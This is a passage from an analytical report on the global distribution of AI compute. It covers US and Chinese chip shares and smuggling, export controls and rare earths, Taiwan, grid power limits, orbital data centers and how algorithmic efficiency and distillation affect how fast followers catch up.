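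Smuggling fills part of the gap. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smuggled chips provide computing power equal to 660,000 H100s, which would be roughly a third of all China's compute. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 of those H100-equivalents. Trade records also point to smuggling through Malaysia. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Errors in customs records could explain some of the difference.

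ChinaTalk estimates a higher total for China, about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, partly because it includes compute that Chinese companies rent from Western clouds. It separately estimated that these companies' work requires 2.8 million, but acknowledges that both figures could be wrong and agree only by coincidence.

The American lead over China therefore depends heavily on what is counted:

| Measure | United States | China | Ratio |
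|---|---|---|---|
| Large clusters by location, May 2025 | About 75% | 15% | 5 to 1 |
| Compute added since 2022, by destination | 72% | About 10% | 7 to 1 |
| Compute by owner at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips | At least 75% | 8 to 9% | About 9 to 1 |
| AI chip output in 2026 | 100 units | 1 to 2 units | 50 or 100 to 1 |

The ratio for output is so much larger because most of China's compute came from foreign chips. If the US could completely stop China from importing, smuggling or renting those chips, the US lead would grow quickly. Suppose Americans own 90 units of compute and the Chinese own 10, and the American total grows 3.3-fold in a year, adding 207 units to reach 297. If Chinese factories made 2% as much as the Americans added, China would gain about 4 units, and the ratio would go from 9 to 1 to about 21 to 1. Any leak in the controls would make the US lead grow more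 slowly.

### Would a lead in chips last?

The argument for lasting dominance is that a country with more chips can run more AI workers, who speed up its economy and its research, which lets it build more and better chips. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a version of this argument in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, writing that if China couldn't get millions of chips, the US and its allies might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one, because AI can help build better AI. His company competes with Chinese developers and would benefit from export controls on chips.

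American companies have nine times the compute of Chinese companies, which mainly lets them run more copies of their models. Their lead in quality is much smaller. The best Chinese open-weight models trail the best closed models by only about half a year, partly because Chinese developers can use published methods and train on other models' answers.

Those copies may do much less for economic growth than their number suggests. Suppose AI can speed up some of an economy's work but not the rest:

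growth in output = 1 ÷ (share AI can't speed up + share it can ÷ speedup)

If AI speeds up 40% of the work tenfold, output rises by 56%. With nine times as much AI labor, the speedup might be 90-fold, but output would rise by only 65%, because the other 60% of the work would still take as long as before. If AI could speed up 95% of the work, the same speedups would multiply output by 6.9 and 16.5, giving the country with more AI labor a large lead. The argument that controlling the chip supply chain leads to lasting dominance therefore depends on AI doing nearly all work, including physical work. If robots became the limiting factor, China's huge manufacturing base could help it.

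Chip manufacturing could also stall the loop. A batch of advanced chips takes about three months to make, so even an unlimited number of AI engineers would have to wait for the results of each experiment. AI could shorten this process through better simulation, but it could also speed up Chinese engineers' efforts to copy ASML's machines. Those engineers already know that the machines work, which ASML didn't know when it started.

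Finally, the leader has to keep growing at least as fast as its rival. If both countries' compute grows by a constant factor each year, the time the rival needs to catch up is:

years = log(current ratio) ÷ log(rival's growth factor ÷ leader's growth factor)

With a 9-to-1 American lead in compute, and American compute growing 3.3-fold a year, China would need about 11 years to catch up if its own compute grew fourfold a year, and about 5 years if it grew fivefold. If both countries' compute grew at the same rate, China would never catch up. American growth is likely to slow at some point, since no country can keep tripling its spending on data centers.

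Britain tried to keep a similar lead in the Industrial Revolution by banning the export of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. Samuel Slater memorized how the machines worked, left anyway in 1789, and soon helped build a cotton mill in Rhode Island. EUV machines are too complicated for one person to memorize, so the embargo on them has a better chance of lasting for years. But the lead would be permanent only if the embargo held until China had no way to catch up.

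A country might gain decisive power through military uses of AI without first outgrowing its rival. But China would still have more than 600 nuclear warheads, and the leader would need a way to overcome that deterrent to impose its will. A large lead in chips could let the US shape how other countries use AI for a decade or more, but the evidence for permanent dominance is weak.

### How China could respond

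China's most effective retaliation so far has involved rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets, motors and chipmaking equipment. China refines about 90% of the world's supply. In April 2025 it began requiring export licenses for seven of them, and Ford stopped production at a Chicago factory for a week because it ran out of magnets. In October 2025 China announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export some products containing even traces of Chinese rare earths. Within weeks it suspended those rules for a year, and the US suspended a rule extending its own export controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

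That exchange suggests that China can limit how far the US goes. The US and its partners haven't yet replaced Chinese refining, but they eventually could. Doing so would take years of investment but would be easier than building an EUV machine. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* warns that members of Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure the AI supply chain with partner countries, still depend on countries outside the group for raw minerals. Each side is racing to end its dependence on the other, and this will probably be easier for the US and its partners than for China.

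The AI export controls that China's commerce ministry proposed on October 16, 2026 would give China much less leverage. The draft covers 23 technologies and could restrict Chinese companies from deploying some models abroad. It exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps. A foreign customer that lost access to a Chinese model could usually switch to an American or European one.

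American controls may also help Huawei by removing Nvidia, its strongest competitor, from the Chinese market. Chinese experts made this point in Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026). The Chinese state owns the newspaper and wants the US to drop the controls, but the argument is plausible because more customers give Huawei more money and more programmers for its software. Extra sales wouldn't get Huawei more memory for its chips in the short run, though, so selling China more Nvidia chips would probably still increase China's total compute.

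### Taiwan and the other allies

The US leads in AI chips but can't make most of them at home. A Chinese blockade or invasion of Taiwan, which is only about 100 miles from China, could stop most of the world's production of AI chips. American companies would lose far more new compute than Chinese ones, because the US has already cut Huawei off from TSMC. The American lead would shrink gradually as installed machines aged and Huawei kept producing chips. TSMC's factories in Arizona reduce this risk, but they make only a small share of its advanced chips.

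This weakness gives the US a strong reason to protect Taiwan and could give China a reason to attack if its leaders believed they were falling permanently behind. An attack would also badly hurt China, since its electronics industry buys many ordinary chips from Taiwan.

The other chokepoints lie in several allied countries. The US can threaten to withhold American parts from ASML, but ASML also relies on mirrors from the German company Zeiss. South Korean companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory, and Japanese companies make much of the equipment and many of the chemicals that chip factories need. About a third of ASML's machine sales in 2025 went to China, so American restrictions on those sales cost the Dutch money. Farrell and Newman's argument requires a country to have effective jurisdiction over the hub, and the US has that here only if its allies cooperate.

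These countries own few AI chips themselves. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the European Union's share of the world's AI compute at about 5%. These countries could still use their control over the supply chain to demand access to compute or a say in how the US uses it, but they would have to risk a dispute with the US, which protects many of them militarily.

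### The Carnegie proposal

Phillips-Robins and colleagues want to turn this dependence into a partnership. They argue that the US can't build all the AI infrastructure it needs at home, because electricity is in short supply, local opposition is growing, and foreign customers want their data processed nearby. They also warn against relying too heavily on the Persian Gulf, where Iran struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026.

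Their case rests partly on a financial model of a 100-megawatt data center in ten countries. It assumes that:

- the owner uses Nvidia GB200 chips, rents them out at an initial $10 an hour and keeps them busy 70% of the time
- the site operates for 12 years, with new chips every four, and still has value at the end
- revenue is the same in every country
- investors discount future income by 6% a year after inflation

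In the US, such a data center would be worth about $10 billion over its life. Opening a year late would cost it $543 million, compared with $441 million if electricity prices doubled. The UAE ranks first because a project there takes about 22 months from approval to first operation. The US is second, at 24 months, and Germany is last, at 42. Another year's delay would drop the US to fifth.

The cost of delay follows largely from the discount rate. Postponing $10 billion of value by a year at 6% costs:

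$10 billion − $10 billion ÷ 1.06 = $566 million

That is close to the model's own figure. The assumption of equal revenue matters more. In the model, 5% more revenue raises a data center's value by 8.5%, and the paper reports that some cloud prices in South Korea were 23% higher than elsewhere. At the same rate, a 23% premium would raise the value of a Korean data center by almost 40%, far more than faster permits could. The paper calls its conclusions tentative and describes the broad trends as more reliable than any single number. The model is reasonable evidence that delays are expensive, but weaker evidence for the exact ranking of countries.

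The proposed coalition would be a loose, informal network of democracies. Members would approve one another's data center investments faster, invest together in critical minerals and share research on AI safety. The US could also give members easier access to its chips, which might persuade companies to build in those countries.

Such a coalition could limit American dominance as well as Chinese power. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare hosting data centers to joining OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries, and think even a single-digit share of the world's compute could give a host leverage if it could credibly threaten to take that share offline. But they concede that a Microsoft-built data center in Kenya would still be largely foreign-operated and would need foreign chips and regular model updates. Unless coalition members also owned some of the compute, the plan would put data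 centers in more countries, but the same few American companies would still own most of the chips.

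## Does electricity limit or shift control of compute?

Phillips-Robins and colleagues favor building data centers abroad, partly because American ones struggle to get electricity. A company can't use its chips without electricity, so utilities, town councils and energy-rich governments may gain influence over compute they don't own.

A data center needs firm power, meaning electricity it can draw at any hour. Thousands of chips work in step during a training run, and if some lose power, the rest have to wait. Chips also keep losing value while they sit idle. The investment firm New Street Research, cited by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, estimates that chips and servers lose about seven times as much value each year as their electricity costs. An owner that shut down every night to rely on cheap solar power would therefore lose far more than it saved. The power also has to be delivered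 to one place, because the chips constantly exchange data over short, fast links.

### How many chips can a gigawatt run?

OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 corresponded to about 1.74 million H100-equivalents:

1,743,000 ÷ 1.9 ≈ 920,000 H100-equivalents per gigawatt

Epoch AI's figures give about 520,000 per gigawatt at the end of 2023 and 640,000 at the end of 2024. These ratios are rough because OpenAI rounds its power figures and Epoch AI had to assume which chips the power was running.

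SpaceX's Colossus 1 provides a separate check. It has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips and more than 300 megawatts of capacity, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic*. That is about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, or 730,000 physical chips per gigawatt. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that chips use only about 40% of an AI data center's power. The rest goes to cooling, networking and other equipment.

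The number of H100-equivalents per gigawatt rises with each generation because newer chips do more work per watt. A GB200 draws about 1,200 watts and an H100 about 700, but the GB200 counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents:

2.5 ÷ (1,200 ÷ 700) ≈ 1.46

A watt spent on a GB200 therefore buys about 46% more computing. The largest data centers show the same trend. Epoch AI found that the record for compute at a single site doubles every seven months, while the record for power doubles every ten. Together, these rates imply that compute per watt doubles in about two years:

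1 ÷ (1/7 − 1/10) ≈ 23 months

If that continues, an owner with a one-gigawatt connection could roughly quadruple its compute in four years by replacing its chips, without needing more power. A grid connection is therefore a lasting advantage only for an owner that can keep buying new chips.

### Why new power takes years

Epoch AI (2025) found that a developer can build a gigawatt-scale data center in two years or less. Getting electricity to it can take much longer. The table combines estimates from Phillips-Robins and colleagues, Electrical Contractor, The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines* and the law firm Foley & Lardner.

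| What the developer needs | Typical wait in the US |
|---|---|
| A 100-megawatt grid connection in Northern Virginia | 7 years on average |
| A new power plant on the grid | About 30 months for approval, then 35 months to start operating |
| A large transformer, which changes the voltage of electricity | About 2.5 years on average, 3 to 5 years for the biggest |
| A large gas turbine | 2 to 3 years or more; GE Vernova and Mitsubishi Power have sold out through 2028 |

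Some of these waits overlap, so the total delay is less than their sum. Data Center Frontier's *Project Stalled* reports even longer waits, of more than eight years, for some large customers of PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois.

Utilities also have to sort serious projects from speculative ones. Developers in Texas had requested about 410 gigawatts of grid connections by April 2026, according to Electrical Contractor. That is four times what Epoch AI thinks all American AI data centers might need by 2030. Many developers apply at several sites and intend to build at only one, but the grid operator still has to study each request.

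Permit delays vary too much from place to place for an average to be useful. A new transmission line may need approval from several states and agreements with hundreds of landowners. The US built an average of 700 miles of new lines a year from 2017 to 2021, down from 2,000 a year from 2012 to 2016.

### Local opposition

*Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that voters sided against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on November 3, 2026. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews of industrial projects. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Five of its communities, including Granville and Piqua, banned data centers outright, and four others banned those using more than 25 megawatts.

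At 920,000 H100-equivalents per gigawatt, a 25-megawatt site could still hold about 23,000, enough to run 460,000 copies of a model under the earlier example's assumptions. These limits would prevent the largest training clusters but still allow some significant uses of AI.

A local ban mostly moves a project elsewhere, since developers can look for a town or state that allows it. A statewide ban would matter more, especially in Texas, where OpenAI's Abilene data center is. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa had called on the outgoing governor to halt new projects until legislators could pass restrictions. Such a halt could help companies that already have data centers in Texas, because new competitors couldn't build there.

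Residents have reason to worry about their bills. A Cornell University study of four American grids, described in *A ‘mismatch in timing’* (Arshad, 2026), found that data centers caused $8.25 billion of infrastructure costs in 2025 but paid only $3.12 billion, or 38%. It also estimated that they raised wholesale electricity prices by nearly 20% in California's southern Bay Area. The effect on households is smaller, since wholesale prices make up 30 to 50% of a typical bill.

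### Gas, nuclear power and building abroad

Many companies avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating electricity on site, usually with natural gas. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that getting the equipment takes one to two years, and that on-site generation can bring a data center into operation at least a year sooner. The record is 122 days, the time xAI took to bring a 140-megawatt data center online, according to Ostrovsky (2026) in *What you need to know about AI energy use*.

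On-site gas usually costs more than grid power, and the owner needs spare turbines in case one fails. Ostrovsky reports that nitrogen dioxide, which can worsen lung disease, rose sharply in Memphis neighborhoods near Colossus 1 after xAI installed turbines there. Most operators see on-site gas as a way to start early and hope to connect to the grid later. Google and Meta have favored the grid, while Oracle has borrowed to build its Stargate campuses with on-site gas, as Fortune (2026) reports.

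Nuclear plants offer firm power, but contracts with them often add little new supply. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy 20 years of power from an 835-megawatt reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which its owner, Constellation, is restarting. The reactor's output is enough to power about 770,000 H100-equivalents, nearly as many as CoreWeave owned at the end of 2025. In 2025 Meta signed a 20-year contract for the output of an Illinois reactor that was already running, and Amazon agreed to buy up to 1,920 megawatts from another working plant in Pennsylvania. Those two deals may keep old reactors open, but they add no electricity to the grid today.

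Regulators also influenced how Amazon gets its power. Its supplier, Talen, wanted to send more of the plant's power directly to a data center next door, but federal regulators rejected that plan in November 2024. The larger deal in 2025 sends the power through the grid instead.

The other option is to build in a country that can provide power sooner. In the United Arab Emirates, officials can tell state-owned utilities to put AI first. Finland and Canada have cool climates, but getting power sooner can save more money. In the model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, a hot climate costs a data center about $60 million over its life, while a three-month delay costs about $178 million.

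War could cancel out the Gulf's advantage. By one estimate, the price of insuring $100 million of Gulf property against war rose 19-fold to $5 million after fighting with Iran began. In the paper's model, a long conflict would drop the UAE from first to sixth among ten countries.

### How scarce is American electricity?

Arshad cites the insurance broker Howden's finding that power to data centers has grown 19% a year since 2000, while American grid capacity has grown only 2% a year. Comparing these rates overstates the shortage, because data centers used about 5% of grid capacity in 2025. At that share, a year of 19% growth would take about another 1% of grid capacity, while the grid would grow by 2%.

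But AI's demand for electricity is growing much faster than 19% a year. Ostrovsky estimates that if the trend continues, American AI data centers could need 100 gigawatts by the end of the decade, about 8% of today's US generating capacity. Ostrovsky still expects supply to keep up, because companies that can afford the chips can also afford the power. Gillett (2026) argues in *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* that the US has enough electricity but can't get it to the right places.

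Grids have spare capacity most of the time because utilities build them for the few hours a year when demand peaks. If data centers cut their yearly electricity use by 0.25%, all of it at peak times, the existing grid could supply another 76 gigawatts. For a data center running at full power, that is the same as shutting down for 22 hours a year. Doing this without disrupting training or customers is technically difficult, but probably easier than building dozens of power plants.

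Electricity is more likely to delay and relocate data centers than to stop the growth of compute. Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh told Fortune that she expects 50 to 60% of projects to miss their developers' one-to-two-year schedules. Such delays can still determine which company has enough compute in a given year.

### Who gains when power is scarcer than chips?

At first sight, a power supplier should be able to charge almost anything. A 100-megawatt data center with recent Nvidia chips brings in nearly $200 million a month, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. At $80 per megawatt-hour, its electricity would cost:

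100 megawatts × 730 hours × $80 ≈ $5.8 million a month

Tripling the price would take another 6% of revenue, and most owners would pay that rather than close.

American utilities usually can't take advantage of this, because state regulators approve their prices and they generally have to serve customers in their area on published terms. The Cornell study suggests that many data centers pay less than the costs they cause, which would be surprising if utilities had more bargaining power than the data centers. Power plant owners that aren't regulated utilities can sell to the highest bidder, but they compete with one another and with on-site gas generation.

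Landowners and local governments have most of their leverage before construction. The owner of a site with a grid connection can demand a high price for it, and a town can ask for tax payments or refuse a permit. Once the data center is running, a landowner who has signed a long lease has little left to bargain with. The town can still tax the site and limit its noise, but neither the town nor the landowner can decide what the chips compute.

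Nvidia can't switch off chips it has already sold, whereas a utility could cut a data center's power in seconds. But Nvidia has more freedom than a utility to set its own prices and, within export rules, to choose which customers to serve first. It sells worldwide, and its customers need new chips every few years. They also have few other suppliers of leading chips, while a data center that finds its utility too expensive can sometimes install turbines.

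A power shortage may strengthen the suppliers of the most efficient chips. If a company can't get more than 100 megawatts, it can add compute only by using chips that do more per watt. It would then pay extra for Nvidia's newest chips and have less use for older or less efficient ones.

Scarce electricity probably most benefits large companies that already have powered sites or can pay to secure them years ahead. In December 2025, Google's parent company, Alphabet, agreed to buy the energy developer Intersect for $4.75 billion. A startup can't easily buy an energy company or order transformers for a building it may not need until 2029. The shortage would therefore tend to preserve the current owners' lead, even though it also lets local voters block some of their plans.

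Gulf governments combine powers that are divided in the US. The UAE's government controls the land, the utilities and large investment funds, so it can bargain over all three at once. That could win the UAE a larger share of compute and better terms from its tenants. But it still needs American permission to import advanced chips, so the US could cut off its supply of new ones. The Gulf countries also generate much less electricity than the US, just over 800 terawatt-hours in 2023 compared with about 4,300. The 5-gigawatt AI campus planned in Abu Dhabi would use up to 44 terawatt-hours a year, about 5% of the region's total.

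China has the electricity but lacks the chips. Its power generation rose from a third of the American level in 2000 to nearly two and a half times that level in 2024. Hazy Research's *Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference* (2025) argues that China can make up for inefficient chips by running huge numbers of them. This works only if it can get huge numbers. Suppose China has 1.7 million H100-equivalents and its chips need twice as much power as OpenAI's. They would use:

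1.7 million ÷ 460,000 per gigawatt ≈ 3.7 gigawatts

China generates more than 1,000 gigawatts of electricity on average, so its AI chips would need less than 0.4% of it. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. More power plants wouldn't close that gap, but they would let China add computing capacity quickly if its chip factories caught up.

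### Data centers in orbit

Satellites in the right orbit get almost constant sunlight, and they don't need a grid connection or a town's approval. In November 2026, the Federal Communications Commission authorized SpaceX to launch up to a million data center satellites, each 70 to 75 meters long (Szondy, 2026, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*). The first are due by 2033 (Aviation Week, *FCC Greenlights SpaceX Plan For Orbital Data Centers*).

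Companies have put very little compute in orbit so far. The startup Starcloud launched a satellite with one Nvidia H100 in November 2025. Google launched a prototype with four TPUs on October 1, 2026, to test how well they withstand radiation and extreme temperatures (Rojas, 2026, *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite*). Even if those were TPUv7 chips, the satellite would have only about 9 H100-equivalents. Matching one gigawatt of OpenAI's capacity would take about 100,000 such satellites.

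The contracts are also at an early stage. Google signed a launch deal with Jeff Bezos's rocket company, Blue Origin, on November 19 (Bonk 2026, *Google signs deal with Blue Origin to send satellite data centers*). Axios reports that Anthropic has only "expressed interest" in developing several gigawatts of orbital compute with SpaceX. An operator authorized to launch a million satellites must still pay for them and find a way to cool them, which is hard in a vacuum because heat can leave only as radiation. Orbital data centers are unlikely to change who controls compute before 2030.

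If orbital data centers became cheap, they would reduce the power of local governments and utilities but not of national governments. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the country that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it, so the US government could still give orders to an American operator. Owners would also depend on launch companies. SpaceX, which rents out AI chips itself, launches most of the world's satellites, including Google's test satellite.

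## Do more efficient algorithms spread advanced AI or favor the largest owners?

A developer that can't get more chips or electricity can still train a better model by using better algorithms. Once someone publishes an improvement, a university with a few hundred chips and a company with millions can both use it, so it doesn't necessarily weaken the company's position.

### Access and performance

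*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of greater efficiency. The access effect lets more developers reach a given level of performance by lowering its cost. Training a model to 93% accuracy on a standard image recognition test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. The performance effect raises the level that a given budget can reach. The developer with the largest budget therefore usually gets to new capabilities first, and has moved on to something better by the time an individual can afford them.

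This basic model assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone gets each improvement at the same time, and that developers use only models they trained themselves. In practice, leaders widen the gap by spending more and keeping methods secret, and followers narrow it by copying.

### How long a smaller developer has to wait

If the compute needed for a given capability halves every h months, then after t months it is:

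C(t) = C₀ × 2^(−t/h)

Suppose the leader reaches a new capability today using all its compute, C₀. A developer with one hundredth as much has to wait until C(t) falls to C₀ ÷ 100:

t = h × log₂(100) ≈ 6.64 × h

The wait is about 53 months if h is 8 months, and about 27 months if h is 4. Faster progress shortens the wait but doesn't change the ratio between the two developers' compute. Suppose the leader has 100 units of compute and the follower has 1. After 53 months at the slower rate, better algorithms make each unit worth 100 of today's. The follower then has the equivalent of 100 units, enough to match the leader's old model, and the leader has the equivalent of 10,000.

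These figures change if developers buy more chips. If both developers' compute grows 3.3-fold a year, as the world's stock does, the wait at the slower rate drops to about 25 months, and the leader still has 100 times as much compute as the follower. If only the leader's compute grows, the follower waits the full 53 months, and by then the leader has almost 20,000 times as much. Real budgets have diverged this way. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI spent about $4.6 million training GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100 million on GPT-4 three years later.

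### Measured rates of progress

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated the eight-month figure in *Algorithmic progress in language models* by fitting a statistical model to hundreds of language models released between 2012 and 2023. A halving every eight months means the compute needed falls 2.8-fold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, lists two similar estimates. In 2025, Dario Amodei guessed about fourfold a year, and a study of open models' prices, corrected for cheaper hardware, found about threefold.

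This agreement provides limited reassurance because historical data can't easily separate the effect of better algorithms from that of other differences between developers. For example, if the companies with the most compute also had the best algorithms, researchers using a statistical model could mistake some of the algorithms' benefit for an effect of the chips. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports researcher Parker Whitfill's argument that this kind of bias could mean true progress is up to nine times slower than one such estimate.

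Newer estimates are mostly higher, partly because they include post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to reason and use tools. The guess in Epoch AI's article is that the compute needed falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2- to 50-fold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found a fall of 16- to 60-fold a year, based on the models that reached each capability level with the least training compute between 2023 and 2025.

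Experiments give lower figures. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed 12-fold, and better models reduced it 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a combined saving of about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, extrapolated from small experiments to the scale of 2023's models and estimated a saving of about 2.1-fold a year.

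| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute needed | Wait for a developer with 1% of the leader's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Public methods and data at small scale, 2019–2025 | 1.9-fold | 87 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Experiments extrapolated to 2023's scale | 2.1-fold | 74 months |
| Ho and colleagues | Historical models, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold | 53 months |
| Epoch AI | A best guess for all training | 10-fold (2 to 50) | 24 months (14 to 80) |
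| MIRI | The most efficient models at each level, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold | 14 to 20 months |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. MIRI's figure describes how quickly developers can match an existing capability, which is the relevant measure for followers. It probably overstates how quickly algorithms advance the frontier, since followers can learn from the models that got there first. Epoch AI also doubts that algorithms alone improve tenfold a year. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years after GPT-2, would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, even though the two designs have a lot in common.

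### Do small developers get the same gains?

The halving formula treats an improvement as equally useful to everyone. To see what happens when it isn't, take the straight line that *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses to relate a model's capability to its training compute:

capability = k × log(compute) + b

An improvement that raises b adds the same amount to every developer's model, while one that raises k makes the line steeper and so adds more to models trained with more compute. The paper's main estimate assumes that only b changes, but the paper acknowledges that k might change too.

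Gundlach and colleagues tested this by comparing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. By Epoch AI's reading of their results, the transformer used compute 6.3 times as efficiently in a run of 10¹⁵ operations, and 26 times as efficiently in a run of 3 × 10¹⁶. The larger run used 30 times as much compute. Measured by what an LSTM would have needed to do as well, its lead was much bigger:

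30 × 26 ÷ 6.3 ≈ 124

Most other changes they tested, such as different ways of encoding word order, helped equally at every scale and together reduced the computation needed by less than tenfold. Extrapolating to 2023's training runs, they attribute 88% of the gains, on a logarithmic scale, to the transformer and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it trains on, both of which help large runs more. They estimate that for a run of 10¹⁶ operations, a decade of better algorithms might have reduced the computation needed only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law would bring over the same time.

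The evidence that gains depend on scale is decent, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ operations, and their results are extrapolated to about 100,000 times as much compute. Gundlach and colleagues now estimate the total gain at 3,360-fold, down from 6,930-fold in the conference abstract of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They also didn't run experiments on training data, which could change the result. Patel and Han found that data mattered more than model design in small runs, and they suspect that careful filtering helps small models most because large ones can also learn from messy text. Better public datasets could therefore favor smaller developers even if better model designs favor larger ones.

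In the extreme case, a better algorithm could be useless to anyone without enough training compute to exploit it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses that case to show how a shortage of compute could hold back even excellent AI researchers.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, expects scale dependence to have a small effect when a leading company compares this year's model with last year's, because its compute has grown only a few-fold in that time. In his invented example, the measured gain falls from about 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold when the company tests its new algorithms with the old amount of compute. But a developer with 1% of the leader's compute operates at a much smaller scale, so the same algorithms could save it considerably less.

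### OpenAI's loss record

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published rare evidence about progress inside a leading company. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports how well OpenAI's models predict text after pretraining and before post-training. The measure, called log-perplexity or loss, is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next token, so a lower loss means better prediction. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants AI companies to use it in setting shared safety limits.

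GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a later model that began producing major mathematical results scored about 0.76, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The difference between 0.91 and 0.76 may look small. But if loss followed the scaling law with the exponent of 0.05 from the earlier example, closing that gap without better algorithms would take about 37 times as much compute:

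(0.91 ÷ 0.76)^(1 ÷ 0.05) ≈ 37

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analyzed the pretraining loss of 13 models for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. All 13 were tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, about seven times as fast.

A falling loss could come from better algorithms, better data or more chips, so we can't estimate a new value for h from the record. In the LessWrong post *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests an ordinary explanation for the sudden improvement. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and when it fixed the problem it could apply two years of saved-up research and a large stock of unused compute at once. In that case, the improvement was partly a one-time catch-up, and a smaller developer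 with the same methods couldn't have matched it.

*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, questions the measurement because OpenAI tested on a small sample of text and its models have changed how they split text into tokens. The post still considers the acceleration probably real. It adds that GPT-5.2 predicted text little better than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier, so most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from post-training.

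The loss doesn't measure post-training. Kaplan (2026) names this limitation in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which also publishes Anthropic's loss curve, which falls over time too. Broad indices of capability show no matching break in OpenAI's trend. METR tentatively explains this mismatch by differences in how well models use extra output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). So a sevenfold faster fall in loss doesn't mean that the leader is pulling away from its rivals seven times as fast.

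### DeepSeek's low-cost models

DeepSeek released its open-weight V3 model in December 2024 and reported that the final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, or about $5.6 million at $2 per chip-hour. Meta had used 30.8 million chip-hours to train its largest Llama 3.1 model, released five months earlier, and V3 performed about as well. DeepSeek saved compute by using only a small part of the model for each token and by doing much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers.

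The $5.6 million left out earlier experiments, salaries and the cost of owning the chips. DeepSeek had to run those experiments, but someone copying V3 could skip many of them because DeepSeek published its methods. The cost of being first therefore fell much less than the cost of following, as the access effect would suggest. American companies could also use these methods on far larger clusters.

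### Copying from a stronger model

Followers can also save compute through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's performance with only 3% of its training compute, according to Epoch AI's article. The saving was possible only because someone else had already trained the original.

Distillation may explain why some Chinese developers are closer to the frontier than their compute suggests. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as Minimax and Zhipu AI (the maker of the GLM models) combined. For a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute, the formula gives a wait of 27 months if h is 8, or 13 months if h is 4. But the best open-weight models have been only about four months behind in 2026 on Epoch AI's broad index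 of capabilities. For a four-month wait, the compute needed would have to halve about every five weeks, and even MIRI's fastest rate has it halving every two months. The comparison is rough, because companies also use compute to serve customers and the followers' compute was growing too.

*America's Open-Model Paradox*, by the investment firm Sequoia, argues that distillation shortens the expensive last stretch between a strong model and a nearly leading one. It also credits Chinese companies' own researchers and compute, and expects new enforcement to make large-scale distillation slower and more expensive. A developer could also keep its best model for internal use. Followers would then have no outputs from it to copy, and their wait would probably move back toward the formula's prediction.

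Secrecy about methods helps leaders too. Pilz and colleagues point out that OpenAI described GPT-2's design and training data in 2019 but revealed almost nothing about either for GPT-4 in 2023. Even the loss record showed how good OpenAI's models were but not how to build them. If a leader's secret algorithms are a year ahead and algorithms improve 2.8-fold a year, a 100-fold lead in compute is equivalent to a 280-fold lead.

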